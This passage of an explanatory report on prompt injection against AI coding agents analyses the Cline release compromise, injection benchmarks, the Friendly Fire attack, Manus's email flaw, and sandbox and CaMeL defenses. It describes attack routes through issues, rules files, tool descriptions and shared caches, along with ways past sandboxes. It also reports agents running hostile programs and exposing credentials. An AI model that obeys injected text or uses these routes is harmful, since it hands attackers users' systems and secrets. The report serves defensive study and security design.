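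The best of three simulated tests missed ten of those 14 successes, partly because the simulations did not include the token that GitHub's standard code-download step saves on the runner. Maintainers can set that step not to save the token. They can also load the agent's configuration from the main branch, which a stranger can't change, and treat the pull request's files only as material to review.

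### Starting agents only for trusted users

The simplest fix is to ignore events from people without write access. Wang and colleagues found that only 21 of 1,033 AI-related actions had a setting for this. Among 881 workflows in which outside text could reach an agent or a later script, 335 had an effective check in the action, but maintainers had added one to the workflow itself in only 56. Action developers can therefore protect many more projects by making the check a default.

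Google's official example workflow also lacked an effective check. Google fixed the example after Wang and colleagues reported the problem, but projects that copied the old version have to update their own copies.

The check must also identify trusted users correctly. The Hacker News (2026) reports that RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security bypassed this check in Claude Code Action and could have taken over vulnerable repositories through an issue. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* explains that the action accepted a bot account that anyone could register. Anthropic fixed the bypass within four days of the January report and added further protections by version 1.0.94.

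Projects that want to accept outside contributions could require a maintainer to approve each run. This blocks an attack if the maintainer refuses, but Isbarov and colleagues point out that approving the run restores the full risk. Requiring approval also removes much of the benefit of automation. Projects that want agents to answer strangers without waiting for approval need to make the job safe even when the model follows a hostile instruction.

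### Separating the job that reads from the job that acts

A job that reads outside text should have no publishing credentials, and its GitHub token should be read-only. If the repository is public, an attacker gains very little by stealing such a token. The agent still needs a key to call a model, so the maintainers should give it a separate one with a low spending limit, or keep the key in another process that forwards the agent's requests.

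Leaving a secret out of the job is safer than hiding it from particular tools. Microsoft (2026) found that Claude Code Action could remove secrets from the environment of shell commands, but its file-reading tool did not have the same protection. An attacker could inject an instruction that made the agent use that tool to read the Anthropic key and possibly other credentials.

An agent with a read-only token can't label an issue or post a reply itself. The workflow can divide the work between two jobs:

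1. The first job reads the issue and asks the model to choose a label. It has no write access.
2. The second job receives only the proposed label and compares it with a fixed list.
3. If the label is on the list, a script written by the maintainers applies it. The second job does not run an agent or read the issue's text.

An attacker may still get the wrong label applied, but can't use the first job's output to run a command. The separation fails if the second job inserts the model's answer into a shell command without checking it. Most of the exploitable workflows in the study by Wang and colleagues had a similar weakness, because a later script relied on the model's output. Telling the model to ignore injected instructions can't replace that check, because the same model has to interpret both that instruction and the injected ones.

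Replies are harder to check than labels because they are free text. The second job can post a reply without running it as a command, but the reply may still contain false advice or private data that the first job could read. The risk of leaking private data is another reason to keep secrets out of the first job.

The jobs must also not share files that the second job will trust. A cache is easy to overlook because the workflow may not list it as an output. Khan recommends that jobs with publishing credentials never use a shared cache, even though release builds then take a little longer. The Codex findings showed that the same applies to a shared folder.

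### Publishing without a stored token

Cline now publishes to npm through OpenID Connect (OIDC), which GitHub uses to certify a job's identity. This lets npm accept a release from the approved workflow without a permanent token. The release also includes a signed record of the code and job that produced it, so users can check where it came from.

A project that adopts trusted publishing also has to revoke its older long-lived tokens. Plate notes that Cline had already set up trusted publishing, and the attacker apparently bypassed it with a long-lived token. Cline says it no longer has any long-lived npm tokens. It now also tests whether a revoked credential still works, instead of relying on a management page.

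Short-lived credentials give a thief less time to use them, but they do not make a compromised job safe. An attacker could use RyotaK's attack on Claude Code Action to steal OIDC tokens and gain write access to a repository with them. An attacker who controls a publishing job might also release a package before the job ends. The job that reads issues should therefore not be allowed to request OIDC tokens, and the publishing job should not load anything that the issue job can change.

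### Which repairs would have stopped the attack on Cline

The table assumes that the attacker followed the route Khan described, and considers each repair alone.

| Repair | Where it would have broken the chain | What it would have left open |
|---|---|---|
| Start the agent only for users with write access | Step 1: the stranger's issue would not have started the job | A trusted user could still start the agent on hostile text |
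| Remove the agent's shell and file-writing tools | Step 2: Claude could not have installed the package | Hostile text could still influence its replies |
| Give the issue job a read-only token and no secrets | Nowhere: the attack used the shared cache | The route to the nightly job |
| Stop the nightly job from using the shared cache | Step 4: the attacker's code would not have entered that job | Commands in the issue job and theft of its model key |
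| Use a separate publisher and package for nightly releases | Step 5: the stolen credentials could not have published the main product | Altered nightly releases |
| Publish through OIDC and delete all permanent tokens | Step 5: there would have been no npm token to use on 17 February | A release published while the attacker controlled the nightly job |
| Revoke the correct token on 9 February | Step 5: the stolen token would have stopped working | Any release before that date |

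Cline's maintainers had already limited the issue job's token, and the only secret they had given it directly was the Anthropic key. These precautions were sensible, but they did not protect Cline's releases, because the issue job shared a cache with the nightly job, which ran whatever it found there.

Cline removed its AI issue workflows and stopped using the cache in jobs that hold publishing credentials. Rizwan says any future version will have read-only access and no shell. An agent that only answers issues loses little under these limits, since it can still search the code and suggest a reply. An agent that tests proposed fixes has to run code, so its maintainers have to isolate the whole job instead.

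## How often models obey injected instructions: benchmarks and the Friendly Fire test

Most attacks on the content route work only if the model follows the injected text, and models have become much better at ignoring it. In a 2025 test, two popular code editors carried out up to 84% of injected commands. In a late-2026 test, attackers given 15 attempts compromised the most resistant models about 2% of the time. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but developers report similar declines on tests they have repeated. Attackers who adapt to a defense still succeed far more often than the attacks in fixed tests. In July 2026, researchers got Claude Code and Codex to run a hostile program while a model was deciding which commands were safe.

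### Cursor and Copilot in 2025

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made an early large-scale measurement of how often coding agents run injected commands. They hid 314 instructions in agents' rules files, which developers often download from public collections. The instructions covered 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalog of methods real attackers use, such as searching for passwords or creating user accounts.

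The researchers tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot with approval prompts turned off. They asked each editor to reorganize a project's code according to the rules file, then recorded the commands it ran within three minutes. They ran each test once. The table shows how many attacks succeeded in a TypeScript project.

| Model | Cursor | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.1% | 52.2% |
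| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 41.1% |
| Chosen automatically by Cursor | 83.4% | Not applicable |

Across five projects, the rate for Cursor's automatic setting ranged from 66.9% to 84.1%. Claude resisted more attacks than Gemini in Cursor but fewer in Copilot, so resistance seems to depend on the software around the model as well as the model.

An attack counted as successful if the editor's command resembled the intended one, even if it did not do all the intended harm. Matching only one-fifth of the command's parts was enough, and so was matching a single part that did not belong to routine setup. Two of the researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand. They found that the automatic scoring was 99.1% accurate and that 89.6% of the successful attacks had done everything intended. Counting only those attacks would lower the highest success rate from 84% to roughly 75%.

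The conditions also favored the attacker, since agents are supposed to follow rules files, and some of the commands, such as one that lists the computer's environment variables, look harmless out of context. But the researchers used simple language and did not try the more elaborate disguises a real attacker could use.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference, while changing the developer's request had little effect. In a smaller test with 20 attacks, between 0 and 19 succeeded, depending on how the researchers framed the same commands. A test that used only an unconvincing version could therefore make a vulnerable agent look safe.

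### Seven MCP clients compared

*Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, March 2026) compares how seven clients responded to four attacks in November 2025. The attacks put hostile instructions in the descriptions of tools offered by an MCP server. "Partial" in the table means that an attack went ahead with warnings or limits.

| Client | Read private files | Record the user's activity | Show a deceptive link | Run a script from the internet |
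|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

Huang and colleagues rank Cline and Claude Desktop as the most secure. That ranking is generous to Cline, which failed the only one of the four attacks that leads directly to arbitrary code execution. However, Cline and Cursor ran the script only when explicitly told to, so this result is weaker evidence about injection than the others.

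The table's results depend on both the model and the client. Claude Code and Gemini CLI passed the deceptive-link test because they run in a terminal, where the researchers could not create such a link. But in most of the clients that refused to run the script, the protection came from the model. None of the seven clients checked tool descriptions thoroughly before accepting them, and five did not check them at all. A client that relies on the model for protection could become less safe when its user switches to another model.

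The study is more useful for showing that clients differ than for estimating how often attacks succeed, because it used one example of each attack and gives no success rates over repeated trials. Newer versions of the clients may also behave differently.

### Rates reported in 2026

Developers now publish injection rates in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and risks. The table gives Anthropic's results for three models, as reported by VentureBeat and *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a third-party summary. In the computer-use tests, the agent operates a graphical interface as a person would. Safeguards are extra protections around the model.

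| Model and test | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding, 200 attempts | 0% | Not needed |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, 1 attempt | 17.8% | Not given |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Mythos Preview, computer use, 1 attempt | 0.43% | Not given |
| Opus 4.6, browser use | 80.4% | 7.4% |
| Sonnet 4.6, browser use | 55.4% | 4.1% |
| Mythos Preview, browser use | 0.7% | 0% |

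Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment but was easy to compromise through a graphical interface, so a single rate for a model can be misleading. The safeguards helped greatly in the browser test, but they still let more than half of the computer-use attacks through after 200 attempts.

Later models resisted injected instructions better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

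The true success rate could be above zero even though no attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios. If attacks had a 2.3% chance of succeeding in each scenario, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no successes. The result also applies only to attacks and tasks like those in the test.

OpenAI reported in October that its GPT-6 Sol model resisted 99.99% of direct injections but 97.13% of indirect ones, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. Nearly three in 100 indirect attacks therefore succeeded, and for an agent that reads outside content, that rate matters more than the direct one.

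Independent testers have found much larger differences between models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, in which attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

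Open-weight models, which anyone can run, were generally more vulnerable. Companies that run these models themselves may also lack the safeguards a developer adds to its own service.

Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations and controls the conclusions. It developed 12 new safety tests with Nvidia, but the collaboration doesn't seem to have helped Nvidia's model on the injection test.

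PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests models on longer business tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio, and includes arbitrary code execution among the attacker's goals. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. The company sells security services, so it benefits from finding weaknesses, but its results are a reason not to assume that a low attack success rate on short tasks will hold on long ones.

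### What a 1% success rate means over 100 attempts

An attacker may need only one success. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and the attempts are independent. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%.

Results for two of Anthropic's models show that real attempts are not independent. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which describes another Gray Swan benchmark.

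| Model and test | Success on one attempt | Attempts allowed | Expected if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |

If each attempt independently had a 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would pass 78.6% after eight attempts. Attacks on Opus 4.6 took more attempts on average, probably because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others.

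Suppose, for example, that an attack succeeds 2% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the other half. The average is still 1%, but after 100 attempts in each scenario, the attacker will have succeeded in only about 43% of them. More attempts could never raise that figure above 50%.

Repeating the same text can also produce the same result, since the model and the task haven't changed. The formula then overstates the attacker's chances. But it understates them if the attacker uses each failure to improve the next attempt.

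An attacker who publishes hostile text can reach many agents at once. If 10,000 agents read the text and each has a 0.1% chance of following it, an average of ten will follow it. If the agents all use the same model, the results may depend more on the version of the text, and could range from no successes to a large share of the agents.

### Attackers who adapt to the defense

A fixed test uses attacks written without seeing the defense, but real attackers can study the defense and revise attacks that fail. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defenses against attacks adapted in this way. Some of the defenses targeted prompt injection, and others targeted jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model break its own rules.

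For the automated attacks, a program repeatedly generated possible attacks, ran them against the defended model, scored the results and used the scores to generate better ones. The reported attack success rates in the original tests were near zero for most of the defenses. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

| Defense against injection | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
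|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injection | 2% | 96% |

Separate filters that look for hostile text did little better. Nasr and colleagues tested four, and the most resistant still let 71% of the attacks through. Successful attacks often looked like ordinary business instructions, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked many harmless messages. The researchers still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

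In an online competition, more than 500 people collectively found a successful attack for every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

These results show what a well-equipped attacker can achieve. The researchers deliberately allowed large amounts of computing power, and some of their attacks used a filter's confidence score as feedback. An attacker who opens a GitHub issue usually gets less information, but can practice privately on a copy of the target, as Khan did with Cline's workflow, and post only the version that works.

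The study also found that training on existing attacks did not protect models against new ones. In earlier work on image recognition, only generating new attacks throughout training gave meaningful protection, and only against the kinds of attack used. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a similar approach for language models. OpenAI trained an automated attacker through self-play, partly because its latest models had reached the top scores on common tests.

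The variety of attacks used in training seems to matter more than their number. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, because a large collection can consist mostly of the same attack repeated. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, told reporters that attackers now use long passages resembling code, which models mistake for real instructions.

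### Friendly Fire: a security review that ran the attacker's program

In July 2026, the AI Now Institute, a research organization that studies the social effects of AI, published Friendly Fire, an attack on agents that review code for security flaws. Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov showed that a hostile software library could make an agent run a program on the reviewer's machine.

| Product | Versions | Models | Who approved commands |
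|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.116, 2.1.196, 2.1.198 and 2.1.199 | Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 | A model, in "auto mode" |
| Codex CLI | 0.142.4 | GPT-5.5 | A model, in "auto-review" |

Auto mode lets Claude Code run commands that a model classifies as safe, and requires the user's approval for the rest. Codex's auto-review uses a model to approve or reject requests that would otherwise wait for a person. Anthropic and OpenAI offer these settings as safer alternatives to turning approval off.

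The researchers used Linux and added no plugins, MCP servers or special configuration. They altered a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up locations, so that running a hostile program appeared to be a normal part of reviewing the library. When they asked the agent to test its security, the agent inspected the added files, judged them safe and ran the program without asking the user.

The request may have made the attack easier. Security testing often involves running code, so the agent had a plausible reason to run a program that seemed intended for testing. A human reviewer might have done the same, though a careful one would have used an isolated machine. The request was still realistic, since reviewing unfamiliar libraries is a use that Anthropic and OpenAI both promote.

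The attack also worked on models it was not designed for. The researchers developed it against Sonnet 4.6, then used it unchanged on the other three models. In some runs, Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files did not belong to the original library, and Opus 4.8 noticed that they did not match each other, but both models still ran the program.

Anthropic had reported that Sonnet 5 was more resistant to injection than Sonnet 4.6. This can be true even though the same attack worked on both, because a model that resists more attacks on average can still fail against a well-designed one.

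Friendly Fire doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed. The institute says it repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but doesn't report how many attempts it made or how many failed. The researchers also stopped once the program ran, and did not try to escape from a sandbox or take over other systems.

The researchers told Anthropic and OpenAI about the attack and offered to help reproduce it, although it fell outside both companies' disclosure policies. Neither the institute nor Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports a response from either company.

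### Whether better models can solve the problem

Developers can reasonably count falling rates as real protection, because a model that resists most attacks will defeat careless attackers and force skilled ones to spend more time. Anthropic described "significant progress" in browser use after testing its agent against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. That is stronger evidence than a low score on a fixed list of attacks, though Anthropic designed both the agent and the test.

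David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that injection can ever be fully fixed, but accepts that training models and marking outside text can make attacks harder. He warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" injection, and says a language model may be the wrong choice if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

The two positions overlap more than they first appear to. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. In practice, the positions differ on how much authority to give a model that rarely follows injected instructions.

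The harm from a successful injection depends on what the agent can do. If an agent can only label issues, a 2% success rate might cause occasional mistakes that a maintainer can correct, but the same rate could lead to a compromised release if the agent can run commands on a computer that holds publishing credentials. The second agent is especially hard to defend against an attacker who can keep trying.

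Lower rates also make other protections more useful. David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine their attempts, and that failed tool calls may reveal them before they succeed. The owner can then respond, but only if someone is monitoring the agent and the attacker hasn't already perfected the injected text on their own copy of the agent.

The AI Now Institute gives the strictest advice, recommending against letting any agent read untrusted data while it can run arbitrary code or reach a security-critical system. Following this advice in all software development would rule out many ordinary uses of coding agents, which need to read outside libraries and run tests. The institute addresses it mainly to organizations whose operations are critical to safety, where mistakes can do much more harm.

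Eljan Mahammadli of the security company Polygraf AI agrees that training cannot remove the weakness, but told Infosecurity Magazine that the findings do not rule out AI for defensive work. He blames a setup in which one process reads untrusted data, runs commands and can access sensitive systems, with only a model to judge what is safe. He recommends separating these capabilities and controlling what the agent can do while it runs.

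## Isolation: limiting what injected code can reach

Models now ignore most injected instructions, but an attacker may need only one success, and a hostile software library can run code without any injection. It is therefore safer to assume that an attacker's command will sometimes run. The harm depends on which files the command can reach, which servers it can contact and which credentials it can use. Isolation limits all three from outside the model. Some newer designs also limit the agent's decisions, so that untrusted text can't determine which tools the agent calls.

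### What each kind of sandbox shares with the host

Programs open files, start other programs and connect to the network through the kernel, the core of the operating system. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel and files the code inside them can use.

An operating-system sandbox runs a command directly on the developer's machine, but the kernel blocks some of the command's requests. macOS has a built-in framework for this called Seatbelt, and many Linux programs use bubblewrap. The command can still use the developer's installed programs, so the sandbox needs little setup. But the command can also reach any file or service that the rules fail to block.

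A container gives injected code its own files and its own view of running processes. The developer's files are absent unless someone shares them with the container. The code still uses the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let it escape the container.

A user-space kernel, such as Google's gVisor, is an ordinary program that runs between the code and the host's kernel. It handles most of the code's requests itself and passes only a limited set to the host's kernel. An attacker usually has to break through this program before exploiting the host's kernel. The extra step slows down programs that make many requests, such as a build that opens thousands of small files.

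A small virtual machine, or microVM, has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to escape from the virtual machine. Anthropic describes a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest isolation option for its coding agent.

| Type | What the code shares with the host | What an attacker needs to get out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | The kernel, and all files and services that the rules allow | A gap in the rules or a kernel flaw | Some developer tools don't work inside it |
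| Container | The kernel and any shared folders | A kernel flaw or an unsafe setting | Someone has to build and update an image with the project's tools |
| User-space kernel | A limited set of kernel functions and any shared folders | Usually flaws in both the user-space kernel and the host | Slower file and network operations, and some incompatible software |
| Small virtual machine | The hardware, through virtualization software, and any shared folders | A flaw in the virtualization software or an unsafe setting | More memory and a separate operating system to maintain |

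An unsafe setting can undo the isolation even if the sandbox software has no flaws. For example, a developer may give code inside a sandbox access to Docker, a program that manages containers on the host. The code can then use Docker to start a container with access to the host's files.

All of these sandboxes act on the running program, so they don't have to predict what a command will do. A sandbox that depends on parsing commands fails whenever the parser misses what a command does, as in NomShub, a flaw in the code editor Cursor that researchers disclosed in April 2026.

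### Files, network connections and credentials

Even a strong sandbox is of little use if it contains what the attacker wants. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* therefore tells developers to consider which files, credentials and networks the code can access, and to use separate environments for users whose data must stay apart.

Many sandboxes restrict which files a command can change much more tightly than which files it can read, because ordinary programs need libraries and settings from all over the machine. In such a sandbox, an attacker can't install a program in the developer's home folder, but can still read a password there and send it to a server. Restricting reading to the project would protect the password, but the attacker could still steal the project's source code.

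A sandbox needs a network limit to keep the attacker's code from sending data out. Without a file limit, though, the code could easily get around the network limit by changing a program that the developer later runs outside the sandbox, where that program would have an unrestricted connection. For this reason, Anthropic says effective sandboxing needs both limits.

Developers usually limit network access by listing permitted domains. A proxy outside the sandbox receives each connection and refuses domains that aren't on the list. This works well against a server that only the attacker uses. It is less effective if the attacker can also use a permitted site, as in the Comment and Control attacks, where agents posted stolen credentials on GitHub. Anthropic warns that permitting a broad domain such as github.com can allow this. Anthropic's proxy also relies on the domain name that the program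 supplies and doesn't normally inspect encrypted traffic.

Credentials need a separate limit because an attacker can misuse them without stealing them. An injected command with a key for a cloud service and permission to contact that service can delete the company's data there. The surest protection is to leave the key out of the environment, or to provide one that permits only what the current task requires.

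When a command needs to log in, Claude Code can give it a placeholder instead of the real credential. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the credential only when the request goes to a permitted server. This requires the proxy to decrypt the traffic, which the user must enable. An attacker's code then can't copy the credential and use it later from another machine. It can still send requests through the proxy while the command is running, so the credential's permissions still matter.

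### One harmless command in four setups

Suppose a security team tests its coding agent by hiding a command in a bug report. The command reads a file in the developer's home folder that contains a made-up password, sends the contents to the team's own server, and adds a comment to the startup file that runs whenever the developer opens a terminal. These steps are harmless, but a real attacker would look for a real password and put a program in the startup file.

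The table applies when the model follows the instruction and nobody approves an exception. "File limits" means the command can read files outside the project folder but can change only files inside it.

| Setup | Reads the password | Sends it to the server | Changes the developer's startup file |
|---|---|---|---|
| No isolation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| File limits | Yes | Yes | No |
| File and network limits | Yes | No | No |
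| Disposable machine without credentials | No, the file isn't there | No, though it can contact the server if the network is open | No, it can change only the disposable machine's copy |

Even with file and network limits, the command's output may bring the password into the model's context. If the agent also has a tool for fetching web pages that the network limit doesn't cover, a second injected instruction could make the agent use that tool to send the password out. A network limit therefore has to apply to every tool that can contact a server.

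A disposable machine protects the developer's other files even if its network is open, but it does not protect the project the agent is working on. An attacker could steal the project's private source code or add harmful code to it. The harmful code would be copied out with the agent's other changes and run when someone tests or installs the result. Deleting the machine removes a changed startup file, but not code the developer has already copied back.

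### Claude Code: a sandbox the user has to turn on

Claude Code has a built-in operating-system sandbox, which users have to turn on. It isn't available to commands that run directly on Windows, so Windows users need Windows Subsystem for Linux, a container, or a virtual machine.

Once Claude Code's sandbox is on, shell commands and the programs they start can change files only in the project folder, a temporary folder and any others the user adds. By default, they can still read almost every file on the computer, including those that hold credentials. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to hide, so the user has to name each file or environment variable. The third row of the table above describes the setup of a user who turns on the sandbox and changes nothing else.

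The list of permitted domains starts empty. In an ordinary session, when a command needs a new domain, Claude Code asks the user, who can permit it for the rest of the session or for future sessions too. In auto mode, the agent names the domains a command needs, and a second model reviews them together with the command.

Even inside the project, a sandboxed command can't change Claude Code's settings, the project's MCP server list, the .vscode folder or Git hooks (scripts that Git runs automatically). This rule covers the kinds of file that injected instructions changed in Copilot, Cursor and Kiro. The user can't exempt individual files from it, only turn off the file limits altogether.

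Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude's tools for reading files, editing files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. If the user hides a password file from sandboxed commands, Claude's file-reading tool may still be able to open it. Anthropic therefore says the sandbox isn't sufficient for fully unattended work. It recommends running the entire Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime, which is still a research preview.

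Commands can also leave the sandbox in ways that the user may not expect:

- If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask to repeat it outside. In an ordinary session the user decides. But if the user already has a rule that approves the command, the rule approves the repeat as well, and Claude Code shows no prompt.
- Users can exclude a tool that doesn't work in the sandbox. If that tool takes instructions from a file in the project, Claude can edit the file and then run the tool with full access.
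- If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a Linux package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it by default.

Users can stop Claude Code from repeating commands outside the sandbox and make it exit when the sandbox is unavailable. Companies can enforce both settings for their staff. They can also stop a project's files from loosening the sandbox, which matters because a stranger may have written those files. Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings could allow these repeats even if the user's personal settings forbade them.

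By default, the sandbox also prevents a command from connecting directly to other programs' servers on the developer's machine. On macOS, users can lift this restriction, for instance to test a website they are building, but this opens every local port to the command. Anthropic warns that a local service without authentication could then act for the command outside the sandbox. For example, a command that has no permission to start programs could use an unprotected gateway to start them.

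### Codex: a sandbox that starts with the agent

Codex runs commands in an operating-system sandbox by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, these commands have no network access and can change files only in the workspace, which consists of the current folder and temporary folders. Codex can run commands and change files in the workspace without asking, but it needs approval to edit a file elsewhere or run a command that uses the network.

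Codex makes a few folders in the workspace read-only, including its own settings folder and the .git folder, where Git keeps its records and hooks. The list is shorter than Claude Code's and omits the .vscode folder and AGENTS.md, the instruction file that featured in two attacks on Codex. Users can add protected paths through permission profiles, which OpenAI still labels as beta. OpenAI's *Permissions* includes a sample profile that also blocks commands from reading most files outside the project.

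Enabling network access in Codex may allow more than the user intended, because commands can then contact any server unless the user also sets rules for domains. In Claude Code, permitting one domain leaves the others blocked. For tasks that only need to look something up, Codex's web search is a safer option because it normally uses an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to injected text but still advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

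Codex's permission profiles don't govern MCP servers, connected apps or browser tools. If the system can't enforce a profile, Codex doesn't run the command, whereas Claude Code by default continues without a sandbox. But users can turn off both Codex's sandbox and its approval prompts with a single option, known as "yolo".

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until the user turns it on | On |
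| Where commands can write | The project and temporary folders, except protected files | The workspace, except protected folders |
| Network access | Asks about each new domain | Off, but unrestricted if the user enables it without domain rules |
| Tools with separate controls | File and web tools, MCP servers and hooks | MCP servers, connected apps and browser tools |
| If the sandbox can't be enforced | Runs commands without it, unless the user forbids this | Refuses to run the command |

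OpenAI's cloud version of Codex goes further by dividing each task into two phases. During setup, the container can use the network and the project's secrets to install dependencies. OpenAI then removes the secrets, and the agent starts without network access unless the user enables it. Injected text that the agent reads can't make it reveal the removed secrets, but a malicious package could still steal them during setup.

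Someone who takes control of the agent must not be able to turn off its sandbox. In OpenClaw, an attacker with a stolen gateway token could change the setting that enabled the sandbox container. An outer container or virtual machine avoids this problem if nothing inside it can change its limits. OpenAI cautions that if a user runs Codex with full access inside such a container, a malicious project can still steal everything there, including the user's Codex credentials.

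### Manus: code from an email ran before the warning

Manus, an agent now owned by Meta, runs its commands in a separate sandbox for each task instead of on the user's computer. Each sandbox has files, a web browser and network access. An undated case study by Manus's supplier, E2B, describes the sandboxes as small virtual machines that run on Firecracker, software that Amazon's cloud division developed.

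In October 2026, researchers at Salt Labs reported that an email could run code in Manus, an AI agent. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes their test of Manus's Gmail connection. The researchers first sent an email with hidden instructions, which Manus identified as malicious and reported to the user. Salt Labs concluded that Manus had started to follow the instructions before a security check interrupted it.

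The researchers then disguised a simple JavaScript statement in an unusual encoding. Manus tried to decode it, apparently to display the email's contents, and executed it in the process. The warning appeared only after the code had run.

The warning came too late because this kind of encoded text is itself a program. Executing it is the easiest way to see what it contains, but any harm may have happened by then. Langflow's validator had a similar flaw, because it executed parts of the code it was supposed to check. A safer decoder would treat the text only as data, or run it in a separate environment without access to the network or the user's files.

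Because the code ran on a rented virtual machine, it did not directly expose the user's own computer. Other tasks were also protected if the separation worked as Manus describes. But the sandbox didn't stop the code from running, and it wasn't designed to keep the code away from the current task. The sandbox holds that task's files and has a network connection, which could be enough for the code to steal them.

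Salt Labs showed that its statement ran and returned the expected output. TechRadar doesn't report that the researchers read other emails, stole a credential or escaped from the virtual machine, so its headline about "potentially disastrous consequences" goes beyond the demonstration. An attacker's access to the user's mailbox would depend on where Manus kept the Gmail credential. The code might have been able to use a credential stored inside the sandbox, but if a separate service held it, the attacker would have needed a way to make that service act.

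Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty program and says the attack no longer works.

### CaMeL: planning before the agent reads untrusted text

A sandbox has no way to check whether the user wanted an allowed action. If an agent has permission to send email, an injected instruction can make it send a private document to the wrong person without breaking any file or network rule. Researchers have tried to prevent this by controlling how untrusted text can influence the agent.

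*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a design called CaMeL, developed at Google, Google DeepMind and the Swiss university ETH Zurich. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes, which an attacker may have edited. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

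1. A planning model sees the user's request but not the notes. It writes a short program that reads the notes, finds the address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it.
2. A second model reads the notes and extracts the address and name. It has no tools, so it can't act on any instruction it finds there.
3. An interpreter, a program that contains no model, runs the plan. It labels each value with its source and with the people allowed to read it.
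4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a security policy. The policy might allow the document to go only to people who already have access to it.

An instruction in the notes to delete every file has no effect, because the plan has no step that deletes files and the model that reads the notes can't add one. The attacker could still replace Bob's address. The planning model would not detect the change, but the interpreter could detect that the address came from an untrusted file and belonged to someone without permission to read the document. It could then block the email or ask the user.

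Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks that involve email, banking, travel and workplace chat. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with what they call provable security, while an agent without the defense completed 84%. The first version of the paper reported 67% for CaMeL. CaMeL also needed nearly three times as many tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive.

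"Provable" here means that the guarantee comes from the interpreter and doesn't depend on a model recognizing hostile text. Rewording the injection therefore doesn't help an attacker, whereas adaptive attacks defeated most of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested. But the guarantee depends on the policies, which someone has to write for each tool, and on the interpreter having no flaws. CaMeL also doesn't stop false information, so if the user asks for a summary of the notes, an attacker can still make the summary wrong.

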